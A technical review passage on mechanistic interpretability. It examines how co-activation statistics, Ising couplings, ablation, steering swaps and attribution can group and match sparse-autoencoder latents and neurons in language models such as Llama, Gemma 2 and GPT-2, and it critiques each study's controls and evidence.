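For the earlier counts of 80, 120, 20 and 9,780, the odds ratio is 326 and the coupling is 1.45. *Objective Bayesian Edge Screening and Structure Selection for Ising Networks* (Marsman, Huth and colleagues, 2022) uses 0 and 1 in the model instead of −1 and +1, so the coupling is the whole log odds ratio, 5.79. The Goodfire paper uses −1 and +1 in its main text, but a formula in its appendix gives 0 and 1. The choice changes the size of a coupling between two latents but not its sign.

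In a million tokens, with A on 20,000 and B on 10,000, the measures compare as follows:

| Shared tokens | Relative to chance | Jaccard | Phi | PMI | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 times | 0.071 | 0.129 | 3.3 | 0.65 |
| 200 | equal | 0.007 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | a tenth | 0.0007 | −0.013 | −3.3 | −0.58 |
| 0 | none | 0 | −0.014 | −∞ | −∞ |

PMI and the coupling give a tenfold shortage about the same weight as a tenfold excess, while phi makes it look ten times weaker.

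### What the other latents change

With more than two latents, a coupling measures the association between two of them when all the others are held fixed, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent given the rest. It is the on-off counterpart of a partial correlation, and its sign can differ from that of the association in the raw counts. Suppose a latent for dates fires on 1 percent of tokens. The Friday and Tuesday latents fire only on those date tokens, each on 10 percent of them and both together on 0.2 percent. Over the whole text, the two fire together 20 times as often as chance predicts, and their coupling would be 0.76 in a model of these two latents alone. Within dates, they fire together only a fifth as often as chance predicts, so adding the date latent to the model changes the coupling to −0.45. If the dictionary had no date latent, the graph would show the wrong sign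 for this pair.

Fitting the model exactly would require adding up the weights of all $2^{32{,}768}$ patterns. The Goodfire researchers instead predict each latent from the others, much as Meinshausen and Bühlmann do for continuous variables, but with a formula for on-off data:

$$P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{rest}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-2(h_i + \sum_j J_{ij} s_j)\big)}.$$

They force $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ to be equal, and limit the number of links with an information criterion that requires more evidence per link as the number of latents and tokens grows. This requirement is much harder to meet for latents that exclude each other. By a rough calculation, two average latents in the Llama dictionary that never fire together would need about 3.3 million tokens to be linked, while two that always fire together would need only a few thousand.

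This difficulty may help the method. Latents for different words don't fire on the same token, so a Friday latent excludes a "carburettor" latent as well as a Tuesday latent. In a million tokens, though, we would expect the Friday and Tuesday latents to overlap 100 times if they were independent within dates, and the Friday latent and an equally common carburettor latent to overlap about once. A cautious fit therefore keeps mainly the exclusions between latents that are alternatives in the same contexts. Given enough text, it would link nearly every pair of word-specific latents, and the groups would become less distinct. The amount of text affects which groups appear, but the paper doesn't report it for the Llama fit.

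### What the signs indicate

The Goodfire researchers distinguish three ways in which latents can cover the many values of a concept such as temperature. They summarise the couplings within a group $G$ by its signed cohesion, $\rho(G)$, which is the average sign of the couplings over all pairs.

| Arrangement | What fires for a given temperature | Size of group | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | the same few latents, at varying strengths | small | mostly positive |
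| Shattering | one latent for that range | large | mostly negative |
| Dilution | several latents, overlapping with those for nearby values | large | mixed |

Shattering is another name for splitting, and Dorrell's analysis of optimal L1 dictionaries explains why it is stable. Capture shows that latents jointly represent a concept, but it doesn't show whether the model represents that concept with several features or with one multidimensional feature.

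Clusters with both positive and negative couplings are the hardest to interpret. The GPT-2 weekday cluster has seven day latents that exclude one another and a hub that fires with all of them. If the couplings follow that pattern, there are seven positive and 21 negative pairs, and the cohesion is −0.5. The researchers do not specify a cutoff between shattering and dilution, so this cluster could count as either, even though Clarke and colleagues interpret it as composition.

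Years give a clearer example. Most of the SAEs for Llama have latents for the last digit of a year, which fire every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. An ideal code for two centuries would need 10 digit latents and 20 decade latents. Latents within each group would exclude one another, but any digit latent could fire with any decade latent. If those 200 digit-decade pairs had positive couplings, the cohesion would be −0.08, which looks like dilution, even though the code is cleanly compositional and represents 200 years with 30 latents. To recognise such a code, a researcher has to look at which pairs are positive, because the average doesn't show the pattern.

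### A benchmark with known shapes

To test whether couplings recover known groups, the researchers built synthetic data from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, with six variants of each. Each sample is the sum of one point from each of four shapes in a 128-dimensional space, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million samples, at nine values of $k$ from 3 to 25.

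One test measured how well a few latents, about as many as a shape has dimensions, could reconstruct that shape. The score peaked near $k = 4$ and fell on either side. The coupling matrix, by contrast, had clean blocks that matched the true shapes when $k$ was roughly 8 to 16. The blocks were weak at lower $k$ and fragmented at higher $k$.

The difference makes sense if we count dimensions. Each shape needs one to four dimensions, with an average of 2.6, so four shapes need about 10.5. At $k = 4$, each shape has only one active latent on average, so two latents for the same shape can rarely fire together. The clean blocks appear when there are enough active latents for every dimension.

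Non-negative latents also complicate the idea of capture. Every shape in the benchmark is centred on zero, and a latent can't supply a negative amount of its direction. Covering a circle therefore takes at least three latents, although the circle has only two dimensions. Even the simplest concept, a line segment, takes two latents with opposite directions, and these have no reason to fire together, so some exclusion is unavoidable.

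### From couplings to groups in Llama

For Llama, the researchers used the residual stream at layer 19 and a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK that averages 64 active latents per token. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Record which latents are active on each token.
2. Fit the couplings.
3. Run Louvain on their absolute values, so that a strong exclusion joins two latents as firmly as a strong co-activation.
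4. Keep a community only if its activation strengths vary mostly along a few directions.

Step 3 can group latents that a Jaccard graph would leave separate. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. In principle, the method could also add the isolated May latent to GPT-2's months cluster, since it should be mutually exclusive with the other month latents in dates.

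The pipeline found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, three of the nine concepts for which the researchers had prepared test sentences. It also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This is appealing because no one would think to write test sentences for that concept. However, the researchers don't report how many communities Louvain found, how many passed step 4, or what the same steps produce from shuffled data. They showed that moving activations along known concepts, such as temperature, smoothly changes Llama's output, but they report no such test for the measurement group.

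The researchers also place the Llama SAEs in the dilution regime, where their analysis predicts that community detection works worst because mixed signs don't form clear groups. Step 4 is meant to compensate for this, but it would still pass a topic in which one broad latent accounts for most of the variation. The researchers call the method a workaround, and Goodfire has since developed a replacement for SAEs that learns groups of directions during training.

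### Nine latents and five measures

The study also compared five ways of scoring pairs of latents: cosine similarity between decoder directions, conditional probability of co-activation, correlation between activation strengths, PMI and Ising couplings. It took the three latents that best represent each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and checked whether each measure scored pairs high within a concept and low between concepts. Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the concepts best, while cosine similarity and correlation failed to separate them.

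The failure of cosine similarity counts against using decoder directions to rank measures, as Li and colleagues did when they put phi first.

The evidence is thin, however. Nine latents make 36 pairs, only nine of them within a concept, and the researchers judged the separation from heat maps. The comparison is also limited in what it can show about exclusion. Two latents that never fire together have a conditional probability of zero, but so do many unrelated pairs. Since conditional probability separated the concepts well, the chosen latents must often fire together within a concept, so the test barely tested the cases where negative couplings should help. It also gives no reason to prefer a computationally demanding model over a simple count. Finding one would take a test with dense latents and shared contexts, which couplings can adjust for but conditional probabilities can't.

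### Frequent latents in opposed pairs

Exclusion is much easier to see between latents that fire often. If two latents each fire on 30 percent of tokens, we expect 900 overlaps in 10,000 tokens, and complete exclusion gives a phi of −0.43. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that many such latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. The study scores each latent $i$ by

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\big(\cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)\big),$$

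where $e$ and $d$ are encoder and decoder directions. Two exactly opposed latents score 1, because both cosines are −1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Most latents that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9, and the pattern held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs and for both GPT-2 and Gemma 2.

These pairs fit Dorrell's result that an optimal L1 dictionary can split a single quantity between two opposed latents. The dictionary never needs a third latent, even if some values form a cluster far from the rest. When the L1 penalty is small, the SAE's constant offset is at the median, so neither latent fires on more than half of tokens. This limit matches the top of the 10 to 50 percent range of firing rates for dense latents.

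A retraining experiment suggests that the underlying directions belong to the model. The researchers removed the space spanned by the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, which learned very few dense latents. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of rarer latents did not have this effect. In these pairs, the SAE therefore appears to split a line already present in the model into two latents.

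If so, an SAE whose latents can go negative should need only one latent per line. *AbsTopK* (2025) introduced an SAE that keeps the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values, and reported better results than TopK. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reconstructed language and vision activations less accurately than TopK but learned more consistent dictionaries across training runs.

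Two latents can reliably exclude each other even if what each one represents changes from text to text. In one pair at layer 12 of Gemma, latent 7541 fired on facts about casinos in one text and on healthcare in another, while its opposite, latent 2009, fired on the search for a buyer in the first and on a press conference in the second. The researchers steered the model towards each latent and had a language model judge which latent's examples the output resembled. It judged 4 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71 percent when they came from other texts. The pair may mark which of two current topics is active, whatever those topics are. The researchers caution that they have explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and that some may be noisy mixtures of rarer features.

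### Exclusion from a fixed budget

The fixed budget of $k$ active latents in a TopK SAE also lowers co-activation. An average pair of equally common latents fires together less often than it would if the latents were independent, by about $1/k$, which is 1.6 percent at $k = 64$ and 25 percent at $k = 4$. Varying $k$ in the synthetic benchmark therefore changes both how latents cover the shapes and how much the budget lowers co-activation.

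The effect on Ising couplings can be much larger, because they hold all the other latents fixed. If exactly $k$ latents fire on every token, the others completely determine whether the last one is active. The model can reproduce this rule with a weight that punishes any other total:

$$-\alpha\Big(\sum_i s_i - m\Big)^2 = -2\alpha \sum_{i<j} s_i s_j + 2\alpha m \sum_i s_i + \text{constant},$$

where $m$ is the sum when $k$ latents are active. This has exactly the form of the Ising model, with a coupling of $-2\alpha$ between every pair. As $\alpha$ grows, the fit gets closer to the rule, so without a limit on the couplings every pair could become strongly negative. The limit prevents this, but some of the shift may remain.

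Competition between latents should affect the Llama SAE much less. *A is for Absorption* explains that BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch, so one token can have more active latents than another. The researchers trained with batches of 16,384 tokens, so about a million activations share one limit, and two latents on the same token compete hardly more than two on different tokens. A low limit can still affect exclusion through training, because latents can develop negative components when L0 is too low, as *Sparse but Wrong* found.

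The paper reports no control for the budget. A related problem arises when researchers fit an Ising model only to cases with a high enough total score. *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score* compares corrected and uncorrected networks in that setting, using some of the same fitting methods. One control for SAEs would be to shuffle activations while preserving each latent's firing rate and the number of active latents on each token, then fit the same model. Any negative couplings in the shuffled data would come from the budget and the firing rates. The Goodfire researchers also trained JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer of Llama, and any exclusions in those dictionaries can't come from a fixed budget of active latents.

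## From co-activation to causal effect: groups for countries and relations in Gemma 2

Two latents can fire on the same tokens without affecting each other or the model's output. For example, one latent might respond to China as a country and another to china as porcelain, and both might fire on the word "China". When the model has to name the country's capital, the porcelain latent probably makes no difference. Counts, partial correlations and couplings are all computed from recordings of an undisturbed model, so to learn whether latents jointly produce an output, researchers have to change the latents and see how the output changes.

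### Interaction measured by ablation

The simplest change is ablation, which sets latents to zero during a forward pass. Let $E(S)$ be the drop in the model's score for the right answer when a researcher ablates every latent in the set $S$. The causal interaction between latents A and B is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of their separate effects:

$$I(A,B) = E(\{A,B\}) - E(\{A\}) - E(\{B\}).$$

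In this invented example, the score is 6 for each pair when both latents are active.

| Pair | Score without A | Score without B | Score without both | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Redundant | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Synergistic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | −4 |

In the redundant pair, either latent alone can maintain most of the score, so the score drops sharply only when both are removed. In the synergistic pair, each latent adds almost nothing to the score without the other. If a researcher instead starts with both latents inactive and activates them, the same four scores give interactions of the opposite sign.

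All three pairs could have identical co-activation counts, and ablating both latents lowers the score by 6 in every case, so distinguishing the pairs requires ablating each latent separately.

The result also depends on the scale used to measure the effects. Suppose two latents each add 2 to the log-odds of the right answer, which are 4 with both active. The interaction is zero in log-odds. But the answer's probability falls from 98 percent to 88 percent without one latent and to 50 percent without both, which gives an interaction of about +28 percentage points. KL divergence, a common measure of how far an intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities, has a similar problem because it grows with the square of the change for small shifts. Two latents that push the output equally in the same direction therefore produce four times the KL divergence of one, which looks like redundancy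 even if their effects add up.

### From one prompt to a graph across layers

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* tests the causal effects of groups of co-active latents in Gemma 2 2B. Each question combines a concept with a relation, such as China with capital city. One task covers the capital, currency and language of ten countries. Another translates eleven English words into Spanish, French and German, and a third applies five transformations, such as past tense and antonym, to eight verbs. The model answers every question correctly without intervention.

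Each prompt contains three worked examples. The prompt for China's capital first gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then ends with "The capital city of China is". The method turns it into groups of latents in five steps:

1. Run the prompt through the model with a Gemma Scope SAE of 16,384 latents at each layer.
2. Keep the latents that are among the five most active in their layer on at least one token.
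3. Join two latents in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a Pearson correlation above 0.9. (Correlations like this can also serve to match latents between layers.)
4. Remove latents that fire on more than 1 percent of tokens in a large corpus, then any latent left without an edge.
5. Treat each connected component as a group.

A correlation threshold of 0.9 is less strict than it sounds because the prompt has only about 32 tokens. "China" appears once, so any two latents in adjacent layers that fire only on that word have a correlation of 1, whatever they respond to in other text. The worked examples help distinguish some latents. If a latent for country names fired equally on one token in each of the four names, its correlation with a China-only latent would be about 0.48, and the graph would not join them. But the graph would still join a latent for porcelain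 that fired only on "China" in this prompt to a China-only latent in an adjacent layer.

Edges also connect only latents from different layers. The residual stream carries earlier contributions forward, so a direction that an early layer writes for China can still be present many layers later, and each layer's SAE may have its own latent for it. A long chain of China latents could therefore be a single feature recorded again by the SAE at each layer.

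### Removing the country or the relation

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported around 70 groups for each country-relation pair. Typically, two or three of these groups shifted the output far more than any of the others when ablated.

The researchers chose among the influential groups by hand. Neuronpedia's descriptions of the latents were unreliable. None of the groups from the Spain prompts had a description that mentioned Spain, and some groups for translation languages seemed to be about programming. For the country questions, the researchers picked the groups whose ablation changed the answer most compositionally. They then kept only the latents shared by a country's groups across relations, or by a relation's groups across countries. For translation and verbs,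 no single group was enough, so they combined several.

These are the model's most likely next words for China's capital:

| Ablated group | Most likely next words |
|---|---|
| None | Beijing (97%) |
| China | Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%), Rome (9.5%) |
| Capital | the (12%), China (6.7%), Beijing (6.4%) |

Without the China group, the model names the capital of the wrong country. If the capital group is removed instead, the likely words still relate to China, but the model no longer reliably gives China's capital.

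The table has no joint ablation, but we can still estimate the interaction between the two groups. Removing the China group lowers the probability of "Beijing" by at least 92 points, and removing the capital group lowers it by about 91. Removing both can't lower it by more than 97, so the interaction is at most about −86 points, which is strong synergy. This is weak evidence, because any two ablations that each destroy the answer would give a similar figure. The wrong answers are more informative, since each ablation seems to remove one part of the question and leave the other. But the researchers selected the groups for this behaviour, so a fair test needs new prompts and a different intervention.

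### Swapping in another country or relation

For that test, the researchers ablated the group for the country or relation in the question and amplified the group for a different one. Amplifying a group raised the activation of each of its latents by a fixed share of the highest activation that latent reached on the original prompts. The new prompts asked the question without worked examples. A swap succeeded if the model's answer, at most five tokens long, contained a correct answer for the new combination of country and relation.

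| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For example, when the researchers asked about China's language and replaced the China group with the Nigeria group, the model gave "English" a probability of 71 percent. On Gemma 2 9B, the success rates for country facts were 93, 97 and 92 percent.

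For country facts, the two swaps hardly interfere with each other. If they succeeded independently, both would work in 89 percent of cases (0.96 × 0.93), and the observed rate is 90 percent. This is good evidence that the model combines separate representations of the country and the relation, and that researchers can replace either one on its own.

Here, composition happens between groups. The co-activation graph puts China and capital in separate components because their latents follow different patterns across the prompt. The latents within the China group may all represent the same thing, so a component in this graph is more like one part of a composition than the whole. The amounts and weekday clusters, by contrast, contain latents that seem to represent different parts.

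The verb results show that a group can also mix different properties of the same word. When the researchers swapped in "sink" and asked for the past tense, the model answered "sought" once and "slid" once. The researchers suggest that the group may represent words beginning with "s". The graph could easily combine the first letter with the meaning, because latents for each could both fire only on "sink". Swaps to the synonym, antonym and past tense relations never worked, and most failed relation swaps for verbs produced unintelligible or irrelevant text.

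A group can also miss part of a concept. When the researchers replaced "fish" in a translation question, the model often gave words related to water, such as "sea" or "river". Other latents evidently kept some of the fish content active.

### Would other strong latents do the same?

The study doesn't compare its groups with random groups of the same size and strength, but random latents would be very unlikely to make the model answer "Abuja" to a question about Beijing. Country swaps succeeded 98 percent of the time for capitals, where every country has a different answer.

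Some other successes are less convincing. The scoring accepts "Euro" for France, Germany and Spain, and "English" for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. If the question asks for Germany's currency and the target is France, an intervention that does nothing still counts as a success. This applies to 12 of the 270 country swaps. In other cases, ablation alone could be enough to produce the target answer, without the new group. On the original currency prompt, removing the China group made "Euro" the top answer, with a probability of 64 percent.

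A more useful control than random latents would be all the rare latents that fire on the word "Nigeria" but not on the other countries in the prompt, chosen without a graph. If these latents worked as well as the graph's groups, the correlations between layers would add nothing. This seems plausible for countries, because eight of the ten country groups begin in the first layer, where changing the latents may be much like changing the word in the question. This explanation fits the relation groups less well, because they mostly sit in the last quarter to half of the layers.

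Another concern is that the success rates depend on the strength of the swap. The researchers tried 20 strengths for swapping a concept or a relation alone and reported the one with the highest success rate on the same questions. Country swaps succeeded 87 percent of the time at a strength of 0.05, 96 percent at 0.10 and only 22 percent at 0.25. Relation swaps were less sensitive to strength, succeeding at least 60 percent of the time from 0.10 to 1.0.

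Strength also complicates the comparison between groups and single latents. For each country and relation, the researchers replaced the group with the single latent whose ablation changed the output most. Single latents succeeded in 83 percent of country swaps, 83 percent of relation swaps and 75 percent of combined swaps, compared with 96, 93 and 90 percent for the groups. The researchers conclude that the model spreads concepts over populations of latents. But a group with latents in many layers adds to the residual stream many times, so it may succeed more often because its total effect on the stream is larger. The study lists tuned strengths for the groups but not for the single latents, and a fair comparison would match the total amount added.

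*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares steering with a chosen set of three latents against a matched control of five unrelated sets of three, whose directions have nearly the same combined length. The chosen set produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 samples, while the unrelated sets produced none in 360. The unrelated sets did produce degenerate text in 8 to 54 percent of samples, compared with 4 percent for the chosen set, so strong steering can damage the output without producing the specific effect.

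The semantic-modules study also checked whether ablating groups harmed other answers. The figures below show the model's accuracy, excluding questions that overlap with the ablated concept and relation.

| Ablated groups | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

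The 100 percent scores rule out general damage from ablating the country groups. They also indicate that replacing the model's activations with the SAEs' imperfect reconstructions, as these interventions do, doesn't by itself break the answers.

However, setting a latent to zero has no effect where it is already zero. China latents are unlikely to fire when the question is about the past tense of "break", so most of the specificity comes from how rarely they fire. Amplifying the China group on unrelated questions would be a harder test. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which studied concepts with varying degrees of correlation, concluded that current methods generally don't change one concept at a time. Separate sets of latents could still have overlapping effects.

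### Co-occurrence and mechanism as separate graphs

The correlation edges in the country groups don't show whether an earlier latent helps cause a later one, though they look like pathways because they run from one layer to the next. Winnicki and colleagues avoid this confusion by keeping their sentence-level co-occurrence graph of biology latents in Gemma separate from a second graph of mechanisms.

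The mechanism graph connects latents in layer 20 to latents in layer 21 through a transcoder, a network that reproduces part of a model's computation with its own sparse latents. A transcoder latent reads some directions in layer 20 and writes others to layer 21. If it reads the direction of one SAE latent and writes the direction of another, it provides a possible path between them. The graph for a sentence includes the path only if all three latents are active in that sentence.

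| | Co-occurrence graph | Mechanism graph |
|---|---|---|
| Latents joined | in one layer | in successive layers |
| Direction | none | earlier to later |
| Evidence | shared sentences | directions and activity |
| Scope | the whole textbook | one sentence or passage |

The two graphs can differ. Latents for lungs and oxygen may activate in many of the same sentences even if no transcoder latent connects them. A path may also connect two latents that rarely activate in the same sentence elsewhere in the book.

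A mechanism edge is closer to a causal claim, but activity along a path doesn't show how much the later latent depends on it. Other transcoder latents could supply the same direction, and the change might not reach the output. Ablating the layer 20 latent and measuring how far the layer 21 latent's activation falls would test the dependence directly. Winnicki and colleagues propose adding edges based on attribution, which estimates a unit's effect on a later result.

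Transcoders can also miss the relevant computation. When the semantic-modules researchers adapted their method to Gemma transcoders, only 27 percent of language swaps succeeded. For some prompts, they could ablate nearly all of the most active transcoder latents without changing the answer. They attribute this partly to information in the error term, the part of the computation the transcoder fails to reproduce.

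### Linking units by their effect on the output

Attribution can also replace activation when researchers build the graph itself. In Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, the attribution of a unit with activation $h$ is

$$a = \left| h\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's most likely next token. The derivative measures how sensitive the prediction is to the unit, so a unit that is very active but irrelevant scores near zero. The porcelain latent would probably drop out of a graph for capital cities.

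Parsons and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to SAE latents. According to Clarke and colleagues, they defined co-occurrence by correlated attribution scores and tested whether latents linked this way behaved differently from random pairs when steered together. The random pairs are an important control because steering two latents strongly can have a strange joint effect even if the latents are unrelated. Matching the pairs by strength and by each latent's separate effect would improve the control.

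Correlated attribution shows that two latents matter on the same prompts, but not that they interact. Even the independent pair in the invented example could have correlated attributions. Attribution also tends to underrate redundant latents, because changing only one of them barely changes the output.

The estimate is most reliable for small changes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared an attribution score with measured steering effects. The signs agreed in all 380 cases selected by another score, a coefficient. The coefficient had the wrong sign in 21 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the setting. But when the steering reached five times the maximum activation, the attribution score also had the wrong sign in 15 to 34 percent of these cases.

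Researchers can also skip the estimate and group latents by the measured effects of steering. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) did this for a wedding latent in the first-generation Gemma 2B. Latents with similar effects included ones for ceremonies, wedding invitations, and brides and grooms. A search by decoder direction missed these and found latents for parents and siblings instead. The researchers chose the group members by eye, so the example is only suggestive.

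### Necessary and sufficient groups of neurons

Shilov and colleagues applied attribution to the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, rather than to SAE latents, and on a much larger scale. For each of ten million prompts, they recorded the five neurons with the highest attribution in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together far more often than expected from their separate frequencies, then used the Leiden algorithm to find communities of up to 128 neurons.

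Each community was tested on new prompts. A community is necessary if ablating it changes the prediction substantially. It is sufficient if the prediction survives ablating all the other neurons in the same layers except 17 that matter on more than a fifth of prompts. A third test checks that the prediction changes when everything except those 17 neurons is ablated, to exclude layers that make no difference anyway.

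At least one community passed all three tests, in at least one layer, on 10.3 percent of prompts. In a smaller experiment, the researchers compared ways of choosing the neurons:

| Method | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Attribution | 9.9% |
| Activation strength, three versions | 2.5% to 2.7% |
| Attribution communities with their neurons shuffled | 2.9% |

Communities built from activation strength alone did no better than shuffled ones. This is the most direct evidence here that co-activation is a poor guide to joint causal effect. The result may not apply to SAE latents, which fire more selectively than neurons. Most of the communities handle common phrases, word suppression and formatting. Only 3.7 percent belong to the retrieval and computation class, which would include capital cities.

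One community of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", ablating the six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping only the six and four common neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a divergence of 0.053.

The researchers then removed every possible subset of the six neurons on 100 prompts, after ablating all the other neurons in those layers except the common ones. This let them calculate interactions directly. With all six present, the average KL divergence was 0.06, and removing any single neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together raised it to 0.65, so their interaction is about +0.57. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of small changes, but that can't explain this result, because it would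 turn two effects of 0.01 into only about 0.04. The neurons are redundant, so testing them one at a time would have missed their importance. In a community that copies names from earlier text, however, removing one neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Similar subset tests on the China group would help explain why groups outperform single latents, but the sign of the interaction wouldn't be enough. An early latent and a later one might record the same feature as it passes through the residual stream. Ablating either could then remove the feature from every layer that follows, and ablating both would have no further effect, so two copies of one feature would look synergistic. To distinguish copies from separate parts, researchers could ablate the earlier latent and measure the later one's activation. If the later latent stops activating, the two probably belong to one causal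 chain. If it stays active but the answer still fails, they are more likely to be separate parts that the model combines.

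## Matching latents across layers and dictionaries by their activations

Latents in adjacent layers may represent the same feature, as may latents in two SAEs trained on the same layer or on different models. Researchers can't match these latents by index, because an SAE learns its latents in an arbitrary order. One solution is to run both SAEs on the same tokens and pair the latents that fire together. This measures co-activation between SAEs instead of within one, and it can show whether a group of latents reappears in a different SAE.

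### Best match and one-to-one assignment

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the same text through both dictionaries and record every latent's activation on every token.
2. Correlate each latent in dictionary A with each latent in dictionary B. The result is a matrix with a row for each A latent and a column for each B latent.
3. Choose partners. Best match takes the highest value in each row. One-to-one assignment gives every latent a different partner and looks for the pairing with the highest total, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently.
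4. Discard pairs below a threshold.
5. Shuffle one dictionary's activations across tokens and repeat the search, to see how strong a match chance can produce.

In this invented example, each day and month name makes up one token in 10,000, and every latent fires at a fixed strength.

| | B: Monday to Friday | B: Saturday and Sunday | B: months except May |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all seven days | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0 |
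| A: Monday to Friday | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A: all months | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |

Best match pairs both A's "all seven days" latent and its Monday-to-Friday latent with B's Monday-to-Friday latent. One-to-one assignment can use B's latent only once, so it chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing B's Monday-to-Friday latent with "all seven days" leaves A's Monday-to-Friday latent with B's "Saturday and Sunday" latent, for a total of 1.81. Pairing the two Monday-to-Friday latents gives a total of 2.49, so the assignment matches "all seven days" with "Saturday and Sunday". At a threshold of 0.7, all three of A's latents have a partner by best match, but only two do by one-to-one assignment.

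The best matches also depend on which dictionary we start from. If we start from B, the weekend latent's best candidate is "all seven days" at 0.53, which does not meet the threshold, so only two of B's three latents have a match.

The shuffled run has to repeat the whole search because the best of many candidates can have a high correlation by chance. Suppose every latent fires on ten tokens in a sample of a million. A latent from A will share a token by chance with two or three latents in a dictionary of 24,576, so its best match will have a correlation of about 0.1 even if the dictionaries have nothing in common.

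### From layer to layer in GPT-2 Small

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small. They had 12 SAEs with 24,576 latents each, which gives about 6.6 billion pairs, and ran them on 10 million tokens from The Pile. They scored each pair in four ways. One was the Pearson correlation between activation strengths. For the other three, they counted a latent as active only above 20 percent of its maximum strength:

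- Jaccard similarity
- sufficiency, the share of the earlier latent's tokens on which the later one also fires
- necessity, the share of the later latent's tokens on which the earlier one also fires

They counted a latent as passed on if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some latent in the next layer. A latent with no such partner in the next layer "disappears", and one with no such partner in the previous layer "appears". For instance, a latent for panic persists from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step. But more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and up to 80 percent do in the later layers.

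Those shares probably overstate how much the model changes. If an earlier latent splits evenly into two later ones, its correlation with each is only about 0.71. The split then counts as one disappearance and two appearances, even though no information is lost. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing latents' directions in the next SAE's reconstruction error, to check whether that SAE had failed to represent them. They found no sign of them and suggest that the latents may have split or merged. Another useful baseline would be a second SAE trained on the same layer with a different random seed. The model's activations would be identical, so any missing 0.95 matches would result from SAE training.

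Some later latents look like Boolean combinations of earlier ones. A layer 2 latent for Estonia almost never fires unless two layer 1 latents both fire, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Balcells and colleagues read this as an approximate "and", since both necessity scores are at least 0.999. When either of two layer 1 latents for ongoing states fires, a layer 2 latent for "currently" almost always fires too, which looks like an "or".

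High necessity is not enough to show that a later latent is an "and" of two earlier ones. The later latent must also fire whenever both earlier ones do, as the appellant latent in Shen and colleagues' SAE nearly does with its three parents. Redundant latents can meet both conditions. If all three latents fired on exactly the same tokens, the later one would qualify as both an "and" and an "or" of the other two. A convincing example therefore needs earlier latents that often fire separately.

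Balcells and colleagues also ran Leiden and Louvain community detection on the graphs. The simplest communities are chains of near-copies, one in each layer. Others go from general to specific latents across layers. For example, a layer 2 latent responds to "evidence" in law, economics and science, while a layer 4 latent in the same community responds mainly to evidence in court. Communities can also join things that have little in common. One Louvain community, from a graph that kept correlations as low as 0.1, covers the names "Allen" and "Adams".

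Even with 10 million tokens, 86 percent of latent pairs between layers 4 and 5 were active together on ten tokens or fewer. Balcells and colleagues repeated the correlations with 100 million tokens and found that they changed by only 0.00019 on average. But nearly all of the correlations are close to zero in both samples, so the average could be small even if the strongest pairs changed a lot. They also ablated earlier latents and found that more similar pairs tended to show larger effects, though the relationship was weak.

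Matching was more immediately useful for correcting labels. GPT-3.5 had labeled one layer 0 latent as responding to a geographical location. That latent's match in layer 1 (correlation 0.992) responds to the letters "ria", and inspection showed that the layer 0 latent does too.

### Latents in different models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used activation correlation to compare two one-layer transformers trained from different random seeds. Each model had a dictionary of 4,096 latents, and they matched each latent in one dictionary to the most correlated latent in the other. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the models' neurons instead.

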